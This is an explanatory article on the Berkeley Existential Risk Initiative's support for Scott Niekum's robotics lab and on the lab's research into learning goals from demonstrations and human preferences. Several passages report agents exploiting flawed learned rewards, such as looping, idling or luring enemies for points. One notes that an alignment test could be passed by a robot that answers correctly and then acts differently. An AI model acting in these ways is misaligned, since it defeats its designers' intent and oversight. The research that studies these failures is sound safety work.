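# BERI's collaboration with Scott Niekum's Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab

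## The charity, the lab and the support

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives university research groups free help with purchasing, hiring and similar practical matters. It chooses groups whose work bears on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. One of its collaborators is the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL), which the computer scientist Scott Niekum directed at the University of Texas at Austin until August 2022 and has since directed at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The lab studies how robots and other AI systems can learn what people want of them, and how to limit the chance that they have learned it wrongly.

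Plenty of public material describes how BERI works and what the lab has published, but very little describes the link between BERI and the lab. An account of what the charity did for the lab therefore has to start from the help it usually gives.

### How BERI helps a research group

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, more than $3.3 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and several million more from others. In its first year it ran two grants programmes, one of them for computing, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It later worked mainly on helping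 universities.

When a professor wins a grant, the money goes into a university account, and the university's offices decide how to buy equipment, whom the lab may hire, on what terms and how soon. BERI said its goal was to make operations "faster and more flexible" for university research groups, and to let them do things that are difficult or impossible through the usual administrative channels.

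Research groups and individual academics can apply to collaborate with BERI, which selects from those whose research fits its mission. A selected group can then go to BERI for what it needs instead of its own department. In its 2023 call for applicants, BERI gave common examples such as equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and hiring experts to support research. BERI makes the purchase or signs the contract and pays for it, so the group gets the help free of charge and no payment has to pass through the university's books.

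Hiring is the most substantial form of this help. BERI advertised for a full-time machine learning engineer as part of its collaboration with a different Amherst lab, the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. The job was to write a software library for Seldonian algorithms, which let a user state a safety or fairness constraint and keep the probability of breaking it below a chosen limit. BERI had already found the money for at least a year of salary. Hoag, a former astrophysicist, describes in *About me* being employed by BERI and becoming lead engineer of the resulting toolkit. The lab got a professional engineer in a post it might have struggled to create itself.

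BERI had worked with university groups from the start, but it held its first open call for applications in 2020. That January, it received $150,000 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation to help it establish new collaborations (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2020). On 6 May, BERI offered free services to a wider set of groups and reported over $1 million in support so far (sawyer, *BERI seeking new collaborators*, 2020). It made further calls in spring 2021, with a deadline of 20 June, and in spring 2022, with a deadline of 26 June. The next call followed on 14 July 2023 (elizabethcooper and sawyer, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, 2023). BERI reported total support of over $2 million in the 2021 call, over $4 million in 2022 and over $6 million in 2023. In the earlier calls it asked for longtermist projects, meaning ones concerned with the far future, but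 in 2023 it asked for research that fits its mission.

BERI has since grown a good deal. In 2026 it reported spending more than $33 million on programmes since 2017, across more than 150 groups and projects. That figure is not comparable with the earlier ones because BERI now also acts as a fiscal sponsor, providing a legal and financial home for projects that have no charity of their own.

### Whether the help makes a difference

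In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time, and 28 replied. They reported that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time. They said BERI had made 1% of the projects slower or more difficult.

These percentages appear to be averages over people, not counts of projects. For the 1% figure, 23 people answered the question; 22 put zero and one put 20%, which averages to a little under 1%. Someone with one BERI project therefore counts as much as someone with a dozen. BERI acknowledged in a footnote that the simplified results incorrectly assume an equal number of projects per collaborator.

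Bigger reasons for caution are that about half of the people BERI asked did not answer, and that BERI had favoured people it had helped recently when choosing whom to ask (47 of the 58 in 2021). Those who replied were also rating a free service that they presumably hoped to keep. A researcher who gets a contractor in a week through BERI can say with some confidence that the university would have taken longer. It is much harder to know whether a project would have failed without the contractor, and researchers may not be good at guessing, so the 54% is easier to believe than the 35%.

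The written comments were consistent with the numbers. One respondent praised BERI's help with "processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and another doubted that a certain organisation could have got started without it. There were few complaints, though one person found BERI's advice "generally 90% good but sometimes not". Because the replies were anonymous and BERI published no breakdown by lab, the survey is evidence about BERI's collaborators as a whole in about 2021, not about PeARL or any other single group.

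### Niekum and his lab

Niekum received his doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2013. His advisor was Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, using a score as feedback. He then spent two years at Carnegie Mellon University and joined the faculty of the University of Texas at Austin in 2015. On his faculty page there, *Scott Niekum*, he described the aim of his research as robots that can work in homes and workplaces with minimal intervention from robotics experts. Such robots have to learn from people who cannot program them, and most of the lab's work follows from that requirement.

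A handful of terms are needed to follow it. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot, chooses an action in each situation. A *reward function* is a rule that scores the agent's situations or actions, and so defines what it is training to achieve. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects along a stretch of behaviour. If the rewards at successive steps are $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T$, then the return is

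$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

If a robot clearing a dinner table earns 1 point for every plate it puts away and loses 10 for every spill, an evening with six plates put away and one spill has a return of −4. Training will push the robot towards policies that make such evenings rare.

Nobody knows the right points for clearing a table, such as whether a spill is ten or fifty times as bad as a forgotten plate, or how to score a chipped glass or a frightened child. Researchers have several ways to avoid writing the scores down. *Imitation learning* trains an agent on examples of the desired behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such examples to infer the reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose between pairs of behaviours or outputs, a program learns a reward function from their choices,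 and the agent then trains its policy on that reward function. Companies use RLHF to train chatbots. Niekum's group worked mainly on learning from demonstrations until about 2021, and then increasingly on learning from human choices.

All of these methods can go wrong without anyone noticing, since the reward function is a guess about what somebody wants. The lab's work on safety addressed this risk. In *Research Questions*, on the group's Austin website, PeARL's members asked how a robot could keep getting better at cleaning up a dinner table while guaranteeing, with high probability, that no collisions or spills occur. A high-confidence guarantee of this kind is a statistical statement that a policy meets a stated standard, with at most a chosen probability of error, say 5%. They also asked how to get such guarantees with so little data that the method would be practical on a real robot,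 which is hard because robots are slow and every trial takes time.

Niekum moved to Amherst in September 2022. His UMass Amherst profile, *Scott Niekum*, lists him as director of the lab under its old name, PeARL. The group also goes by SCALAR, for Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics. Niekum's CV, which runs to early 2024, still lists three doctoral students at Texas, and his first two at Amherst began in the autumn of 2023, so for a year or more the group had members at two universities about 1,700 miles apart.

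Niekum explains why he cares about existential safety in a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He doubts that developers can patch every alignment problem, safety issue and social harm after the fact, and thinks designers should deal with many of them while building a system. He gives two examples of how to do this, risk-aware learning techniques and models built expressly so that others can audit them. He argues that research on such building blocks has to begin early because "by the time many harms manifest, it will be too late" to change the underlying technology. One can accept this argument without any particular view of how likely extinction is. The research he recommends is also fairly close to the lab's own.

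On 1 June 2023, NPR's *Morning Edition* interviewed Niekum for a segment about a dire warning from AI experts and their call for limits. His talks had been moving toward such concerns for some years. In 2017 he gave one called "But What About Skynet?", on separating fact from fiction in AI. Between November 2018 and January 2021 he gave eleven talks, from Berkeley to Montreal, on scaling up "probabilistically safe learning" to robots. "Value alignment" first appears in a title in July 2021, and by February 2023 he was speaking about models of human preference at an alignment workshop at OpenAI. The list of talks doesn't show why his vocabulary changed. BERI may have influenced it, but the whole field was changing its vocabulary in those years.

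### When PeARL became a collaborator, and what it received

BERI's open calls, its survey and Niekum's CV don't give a start date for the work with PeARL, the amount of support, or a list of what BERI bought or whom it hired. BERI uses "collaborator" broadly, so the word could cover a few hardware orders or an engineer on a yearly salary, and what the lab gained depends heavily on which it was.

Some other collaborations are better documented. An entry in Teesside University's research database, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund*, lists one that ran from 13 January to 17 December 2021. Open Philanthropy recommended $140,050 to BERI for its work with Professor David Krueger, and $59,400 for the InterACT Laboratory, which Anca Dragan led at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy published a page about each of these two grants because it had earmarked the money for one group. When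 BERI pays for help from a shared pool, there may be no such page. Another $70,000 from Open Philanthropy went to expand BERI's 2024 cohort of collaborators, and the announcement names none of them. PeARL could have been supported from a similar pool in any year, or have had its own donor.

The dates of the open calls do not show when the collaboration began. BERI did not name the successful applicants in them, and it had worked with universities for three years before the first one. In May 2020, BERI said it had so far supported groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. The absence of Texas from that list is weak evidence that the collaboration began later, but it does not show in which year. BERI's annual reports are a better place to look. According to its *Transparency* page, they summarise all of its activities, and there is one for each year from 2020 to 2023.

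It is also unclear whether the arrangement continued after the move to Amherst, or whether it is still running. BERI supports individual academics as well as groups, and it pays for things outside the university's administration, so there should be little to transfer when a professor changes employer. But one respondent to the 2022 survey complained of no longer qualifying for BERI's help after leaving an organisation, and of having to take the work elsewhere.

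Tallinn's grant round in the second half of 2022, just as Niekum arrived in Amherst, included $150,000 to BERI for a "BERI-ALL Collaboration", as listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). That money almost certainly supported a different collaboration from the one with PeARL, which has no entry of its own in the round. The list gives only the initials, but they match the Autonomous Learning Laboratory, the Amherst group for which BERI had been hiring an engineer. The EA Forum's list of BERI's posts dates that job advert to 10 November 2021, when Niekum was still in Austin. The Seldonian project belonged to another Amherst professor, Philip Thomas, whose talks and papers on the subject appear in UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research*. The two collaborations are easy to mix up because Thomas and Niekum share an interest in statistical safety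 guarantees and have for a while shared a campus.

### The lab's other money

The lab did not depend on BERI for its basic funding. Niekum's CV lists twelve grants with start dates from 2012 to 2021, totalling about $8.1 million. Some of that money went to other researchers, since he was a co-investigator on three of the grants and may have shared others. The largest was $1,594,000 from the Army Futures Command for research on joint searches by people and AI systems. The Army Research Office gave $864,415 over the three years to the end of 2023 for work on long and complex decision problems. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $524,605 through its CAREER programme for younger faculty.

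BERI is not on the list. This fits the idea that it gave help in kind, because academics list grants but do not usually list a laptop or a contractor that somebody else paid for. The list includes awards as small as $55,000, for a shared award from Amazon, so a cash grant from BERI on the scale of the InterACT one would probably have appeared. Still, Niekum may have left BERI out for some other reason, or its support may have come after early 2024, when the CV ends.

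Three of the grants have titles directly about safety or statistical confidence: a $470,000 NSF award for "high confidence" learning, begun in August 2016; the CAREER award for safe and efficient robot learning from demonstration, begun in June 2018; and $100,000 from the University of Texas for "probabilistically safe and correct" imitation learning, begun in June 2019. They total nearly $1.1 million, and all three began before BERI published its first open call.

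## Learning goals from demonstrations, with measured risk: 2018 to 2021

Suppose a robot watches someone clear a dinner table three times without spilling anything. The demonstrations can't show how bad a spill would be, so many reward functions fit them. If the robot's software picks one and trains on it, the robot may pursue the wrong goal with no indication that the goal is uncertain. The demonstrator may also be clumsy, in which case a robot that imitates them faithfully will be clumsy too. The Austin lab worked on both problems between 2018 and 2021.

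Daniel Brown, Niekum's doctoral student from 2016 to 2020, was first author of all six main papers. In the acknowledgements, Brown and his co-authors credit the NSF and, from 2019, military research offices. They do not mention BERI in any of the six papers.

### Putting a limit on the loss

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) described a hospital robot trained by example to get patients out of bed. The hospital would want to know in advance how far the robot's policy might fall short of the best policy under the demonstrator's real reward function. If the possible shortfall is too large, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. They published their method for estimating this shortfall at the AAAI conference in 2018.

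They began with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that draws a large sample of reward functions, in which the ones that better explain the demonstrations turn up more often. For each sampled reward function $R$ they computed the loss

$$L(R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R,$$

where $V^*_R$ is the average return of the best possible policy under $R$, and $V^{\pi}_R$ is the average return of the robot's policy $\pi$. They then sorted the losses. The loss 95% of the way up the list is the *value at risk*, a measure from finance: if the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true loss is no larger. A finite sample can put that point slightly too low, so they moved further up the list until they were 95% confident of having passed it. This second 95% covers only bad luck in the sampling. It offers no protection if the model itself is wrong.

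In 200 randomly generated grid worlds, Brown and Niekum's bound held about 98% of the time. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as theirs was with one, which would make it useless to a hospital. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the older bound covers reward functions that the demonstrations make very unlikely, while the new one discounts them.

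A driving simulation showed why the discounting matters. Brown and Niekum gave their program one 100-step demonstration of a car changing lanes at random without hitting anything. The program then had to rank three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The new method ranked them in that order. A worst-case method that compared only how often each situation occurred put the safe driver last. Collisions are rare, but a car is always in some lane, so a preference for the right lane looked like the bigger departure from the demonstration.

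The limit depends on a setting for the demonstrator's reliability, which the user has to choose in advance. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random a fifth of the time and set the reliability too high, the method often underestimated the true loss. They left the question of how to choose the setting to future work.

Brown returned to the question about the hospital robot after becoming a professor at the University of Utah. His CV lists a 2024 paper on using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to assess whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations. The lab had to replace the computation in the 2018 method, which solves a complete planning problem for every reward function it evaluates. This is feasible on a grid of 81 squares but not for a video game.

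### Learning to do better than the teacher

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator appear nearly optimal, so a robot that learns from poor demonstrations performs poorly. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward function that explains the ranking.

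To connect rewards with rankings, they used the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. If two stretches of behaviour A and B have returns $G_A$ and $G_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G_A}}{e^{G_A} + e^{G_B}}.$$

With returns of 2 and 1, this gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39+2.72) \approx 0.73$, so the person picks A about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A difference of 5 gives over 99%. The formula therefore allows for mistakes, which become rarer as the difference grows.

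T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each situation, adjusting the network until the formula gives the observed rankings a high probability. A dozen demonstrations make only 66 pairs, too few to train a network, so Brown and colleagues cut thousands of short clips from them. They assumed that a clip from a better demonstration was usually the better clip. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward.

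Learning from ranked demonstrations can lead to better performance than the best demonstration because the ranking shows which direction is better, and training can keep going in that direction. Suppose one person puts away two plates in an evening, another four and another six, and they are ranked by those numbers. A reward function that counts plates explains the ranking, and it also gives a higher return for ten plates, which nobody managed. Whether the learned reward stays accurate beyond the demonstrations has to be tested.

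Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs and ranked them by true score, but hid the scores from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, and in four it more than doubled that demonstration's score. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32. In Hero, the one game where it did worse, it scored 0 against 13,235. These figures are for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have done worse.

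The high scores did not always mean that T-REX had learned the goal well. In Q\*bert, it scored over 32,000 against a best demonstration of 800, although the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The policy had learned to score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones.

Results were also mixed for simulated robots, where the task was to run forward as fast as possible. T-REX clearly beat its demonstrations with a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah" at every level of demonstration quality. With a four-legged "ant", it did worse than the best demonstration when given the larger and better of two sets of demonstrations.

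Most of these experiments used perfect rankings, which people do not supply. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations, the workers labeled 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games, which is a better guide to practical use than the seven out of eight it achieved with perfect rankings.

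In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the need for a human ranking. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and ranks the noisier behaviour as worse. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks.

Researchers still compare new methods with both systems, but some have dropped their assumptions. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) uses the data to estimate how skilled different demonstrators are. It argues that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks, and that a reward function fixed in advance can mislead an agent in situations the demonstrations never covered. The formula has lasted better than the assumptions. Paul Christiano and colleagues had already used it in 2017 to learn from human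 choices, collecting thousands of labels during training, and it became the usual starting point for RLHF.

### Many reward functions instead of one

T-REX returns a single reward function, with no measure of how much to trust it. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) combined T-REX's rankings with the 2018 sampling approach in a method called Bayesian REX.

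1. A neural network learns to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, or features. It trains on the demonstrations, using the rankings and several tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next screen or guessing how much time separates two screens.
2. The program freezes those features and writes the reward as a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of situation $s$ and $w$ is a list of weights. The return of a demonstration is then $w \cdot \Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the total of its features. The program has to add up these totals only once.
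3. Starting from random weights, the program repeatedly proposes a small change. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to check how well the new weights explain the rankings, and accepts or rejects the change accordingly. Over many steps it collects weights roughly in proportion to their plausibility.
4. To judge a policy, the program runs it, averages its feature totals, and multiplies them by every sampled set of weights. This gives one predicted return per reward function. The return 5% of the way up the sorted list is a lower bound that the policy should exceed with 95% probability.

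The newer technique produced 100,000 sampled reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop, while the older one would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to produce one. The older technique still did better in small grid worlds when it had more than five flawless demonstrations and no rankings. In all five Atari games tested, policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration.

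Brown and colleagues then tested whether the lower bound could expose a policy that exploits a wrong reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, longer games usually meant higher scores, so a learned reward function might give a little credit for each moment of survival. They wrote a policy that did nothing and survived for nearly 100,000 steps, until the game timed out. Its true score was 0, but its predicted average return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best real player in the test. Its lower bound was −1,557, against 31.5 for that player, so anyone choosing by the lower bound would have rejected the idle policy.

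Breakout was harder. The table compares an idle policy that never released the ball with a partly trained player and a strong policy trained on the most probable of the sampled reward functions.

| Breakout policy | True score | Predicted average | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained player | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Strong policy | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
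| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The first lower bounds were too low for the best policy and too high for the useless one. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings didn't show whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good or bad. Adding one correctly ranked example of each of the two policies fixed both errors. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is bad or merely unfamiliar, and in practice it is best treated as a reason to ask a person.

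### Choosing how much risk to take

Bayesian REX evaluates an existing policy. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) used the same kind of uncertainty about the reward function to choose the policy. Earlier methods usually optimised either for the average over plausible reward functions, which can make a policy reckless, or for the worst of them, which can make it so cautious that, for example, a car never merges onto a busy motorway.

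Their method, BROIL, mixes the average with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. If $X$ is how well a policy does, which varies with the reward function, BROIL looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average}(X) + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{CVaR}(X).$$

The user chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 only the average counts, and at 0 only the bad cases do.

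Suppose policy A scores 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, while policy B always scores 3. The probabilities describe uncertainty about what the person wants, so there is a one in ten chance that A does something the person would consider terrible. A has the better average, $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$, but in the worst tenth of cases it scores −50 and B still scores 3. If the mixture gives weight $\lambda$ to the average and $1-\lambda$ to the worst tenth, A scores $4\lambda - 50(1-\lambda)$. This exceeds 3 only if $\lambda$ is above 53/54, or about 0.98, so a 2% weight on the worst tenth is enough to favour B.

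CVaR accounts for how bad the worst cases get. The value at risk used in the 2018 paper marks only where those cases begin, so a −50 and a −5,000 beyond that point count the same. Value at risk is also intractable to optimise in general, whereas BROIL's CVaR objective can be written as a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Brown and colleagues solved cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

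They illustrated it with a factory that must either replace ageing machine parts at a roughly known cost or do nothing and risk damage. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive. With $\lambda = 1$ the policy never replaced anything. As $\lambda$ fell, it began to replace parts some of the time, and at $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced parts in the oldest machines. Accepting slightly worse average results greatly improved the results in bad cases.

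In the other example, a demonstrator crossed a grid on white squares and avoided red ones, but never showed what to do in a corner where the short way out was red. Brown and colleagues tried two versions of BROIL at the same level of caution, $\lambda = 0$. When they measured performance relative to the demonstrator, the policy avoided red completely. When they measured the return itself, the policy cut through one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and the longer route used more of them. A user therefore has to decide what to be cautious about as well as how cautious to be. Brown and colleagues wrote that BROIL "does not guarantee safety", since it protects only against the uncertainty represented in the program.

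Both examples were tiny, and the original method needed a finite list of states and known rules for how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) kept the objective but replaced the linear program with gradual improvement by trial and error, which let the method handle continuous movement and unknown rules.

### A driver's test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked in *Value Alignment Verification* whether a short test, like a driving test, could establish that a robot's goals match those of its buyer, who may know nothing about how it learned. They called a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. The robot's own reward function may differ, as long as every action it leads to is optimal under the human's. Anca Dragan of Berkeley was a co-author, and the paper appeared at a conference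 in 2021.

In the simplest case the human and the robot both score situations as weighted sums of the same features. Take any situation where action $a$ is best for the human and action $b$ is not. If $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_b$ are the feature totals that follow from each action, then a robot with weights $w'$ should satisfy

$$w' \cdot (\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0.$$

Each such inequality rules out some weights, and a robot whose weights satisfy all of them is certain to be aligned. Many of the inequalities are redundant, so the tester can discard them and use a much shorter list for every robot of this kind. The robot doesn't have to reveal its weights, because the tester can instead show it pairs of routes and ask which it prefers.

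In one grid world, the human's reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for water. Two questions were enough to test a robot. One was whether it would rather finish than keep wandering, and the other was whether it would rather walk on land than through water. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, one six-question test classified the robots with 100% accuracy. In a pilot with preferences from real people, the accuracy was 72%, which is far too low to certify a robot.

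The test assumes that the robot always acts optimally for some reward function. Brown and colleagues proved that without this assumption, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a robot acting at random might happen to give the right answer every time. The test also assumes that the robot's answers match how it will act later, so a robot that answered correctly and then acted differently would pass.

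*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a doctoral dissertation, credits Brown and colleagues with formally introducing the verification problem. Its own methods train robots to follow people's preferences and do not address verification. Researchers have probably stayed interested in the problem for longer than in Brown and colleagues' particular test.

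### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees hold only if the features and the model of the human are right. Suppose a table-clearing robot's features include plates and spills but not whether a child is frightened. No sampled reward function can penalise frightening the child. A policy that does so may still score very well under all 100,000 of them, and its lower bound will then be high. More samples won't help, since they come from the same limited set. The robot could also answer every question in the alignment test correctly and still frighten the child.

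Brown and colleagues acknowledged this in the Bayesian REX paper, where they listed good features, adequate sampling and accurate preferences as conditions for the bounds and left the detection of missing features to future work. In the verification paper they replied that a neural network can learn very complex features, and that other researchers had built robots that detect when their features can't explain a person's corrections and ask for new features. This method helps when somebody corrects the robot, but it helps less with a danger that never came up while anyone was watching.

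The other weak point is the model of the human. The 2018 bounds depend on setting the right level of trust in the demonstrator. T-REX and Bayesian REX assume that people choose between stretches of behaviour by their total reward. Niekum and other colleagues later challenged this assumption with a model based on regret. If people choose in some other way, even sincere answers can lead the program to the wrong conclusion, and more answers may only strengthen that conclusion.

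## What human choices reveal about goals: 2022 to 2025

The assumption that people compare returns also underlies the RLHF that companies use to train chatbots. Starting in 2022, around the time he moved to Amherst, Niekum and several outside collaborators argued that people usually judge something other than returns.

### Returns and regrets

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each step it takes, and its destination is 10 steps away. In clip A the van drives three steps towards the destination, and in clip B it drives three steps away from it. Most people would surely pick A, even though both clips have a return of −3 and someone who compares returns should be equally likely to pick either.

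Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done from its starting point. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. Another car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. Only the second car has lost points by the end of its clip, so comparing returns favours the first.

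A *preference model* is an assumption about how a person's hidden reward function produces the choices they make. Under the usual one, the partial return model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_A - G_B)}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula in a shorter form. For the regret model, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest average return that an agent could collect from situation $s$ onwards. If chance plays no part, then

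$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[G_A + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)}}.$$

The van starts with $V^* = -10$. Clip A ends 7 steps from the destination, so its regret is $-10 - (-3 - 7) = 0$. Clip B ends 13 steps away, so its regret is $-10 - (-3 - 13) = 6$. The regret model therefore predicts that over 99% of people will choose A.

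When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues add up the regret of each action, which is the gap between the best average return available and the average return after taking that action. This removes the effect of luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high return but still has some regret, because the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

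### Which answers could reveal the goal

Knox and colleagues asked which kind of hypothetical judge would be more informative if it gave unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips. They proved that if the judge compares regrets, the answers always contain enough information to find a reward function with the same best policies as the judge's own. Regret is never negative, and a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. The top-ranked clips therefore show which actions are best in every situation.

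Judgments based on returns can't always reveal a person's goal, because two different goals can produce identical answers. Take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe option worth 0. The gamble gains 0.5 on average, so it is worth taking. If the prize falls to 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average. A judge who always prefers the higher return will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing third in both cases, so the answers can't show whether to gamble. A judge who prefers lower regret will choose the gamble in the first case, even when it loses, and the safe option in the second.

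People who compare clips by their returns do reveal more if they make occasional mistakes, since the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are. But this works only if the mistakes closely follow the assumed formula. Even then, a problem can remain. If we add 2 points to the reward for every step, the van earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1. Clips of the same length all gain the same amount, so the predicted choices between them don't change, but the best policy is now to drive around forever.

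Knox and colleagues also used simulations on 100 random delivery maps to compare how the models performed with limited data. Each model learned from answers it had generated itself. With 300 answers per map, the regret model led to near-optimal driving on 97 maps and the return model on 86.

### Asking people about a delivery van

To test whether people judge by regret, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. The grid also had coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips.

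Of the 143 participants, the researchers dropped 58 for poor answers to a quiz about the rules and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices. They then measured how well each model predicted choices they had not used to fit it. In the table, a lower loss means better predictions, and the last column converts the loss into the rough probability that the model gave to a typical answer.

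| Preference model | Loss | Rough probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Same ingredients as regret, with adjustable weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model did better than the return model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The last row suggests one reason. When the researchers fitted the weights to the data, they found that people counted the end of the clip almost as much as the return, as the regret model predicts, but counted the starting point only about half as much. People seem to have made some allowance for a bad start, though less than the formula requires.

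The researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This is a good way to tell the models apart, but it means the gap between them could be smaller on ordinary data.

The models differed more in the driving they produced. With the first batch of human answers, the return model always led to worse-than-random driving and the regret model always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues then collected a second batch of pairs chosen to help the return model. With both batches, either model could produce near-optimal driving from about 180 answers, and the regret model did so more often with fewer.

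This is decent evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends. But it comes from one small game with no element of chance, played by people who had just learned the exact value of everything in it, which people judging a household robot or a chatbot don't know.

### Why the wrong assumption often works

If people judge by regret, it is odd that RLHF has worked so well while assuming they judge by returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which they presented at AAAI in 2024.

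They considered what a standard program learns from people who judge by regret. The program looks for a number to attach to each action, such that the totals explain people's choices. It treats these numbers as rewards, but the numbers that fit best are *optimal advantages*. The optimal advantage of an action is the amount by which it changes the average return compared with the best available action:

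$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The best action always has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. For the van, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, since it wastes one move and requires another to undo it.

Mistaking these numbers for rewards is harmless if they are exactly right. No policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy collects 0 only by taking the best action every time, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward function. Training can also be faster, because the agent finds out at once whether a move was good instead of waiting to see whether it reaches its destination. In simulations, Knox and colleagues found that agents learned faster this way than from the true rewards.

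Suppose the program mistakenly adds 1.5 to every number. The error cancels out when people choose between clips of equal length, so their choices can't reveal it. A step towards the destination now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so the van gains 1 point each time it drives back and forth, and it will do so for ever. If the program instead picks the action with the highest number at each step, the error does no damage, since 1.5 is still more than −0.5.

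Knox and colleagues tested this reasoning in 1,080 simulated runs. They predicted that treating the numbers as rewards would bias an agent against finishing a task if it could gain points by looping, and towards finishing if every loop lost points. The two ways of using the numbers led to different performance in 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. Telling the agent that it could earn nothing more after a task ended reduced the bias but did not remove it.

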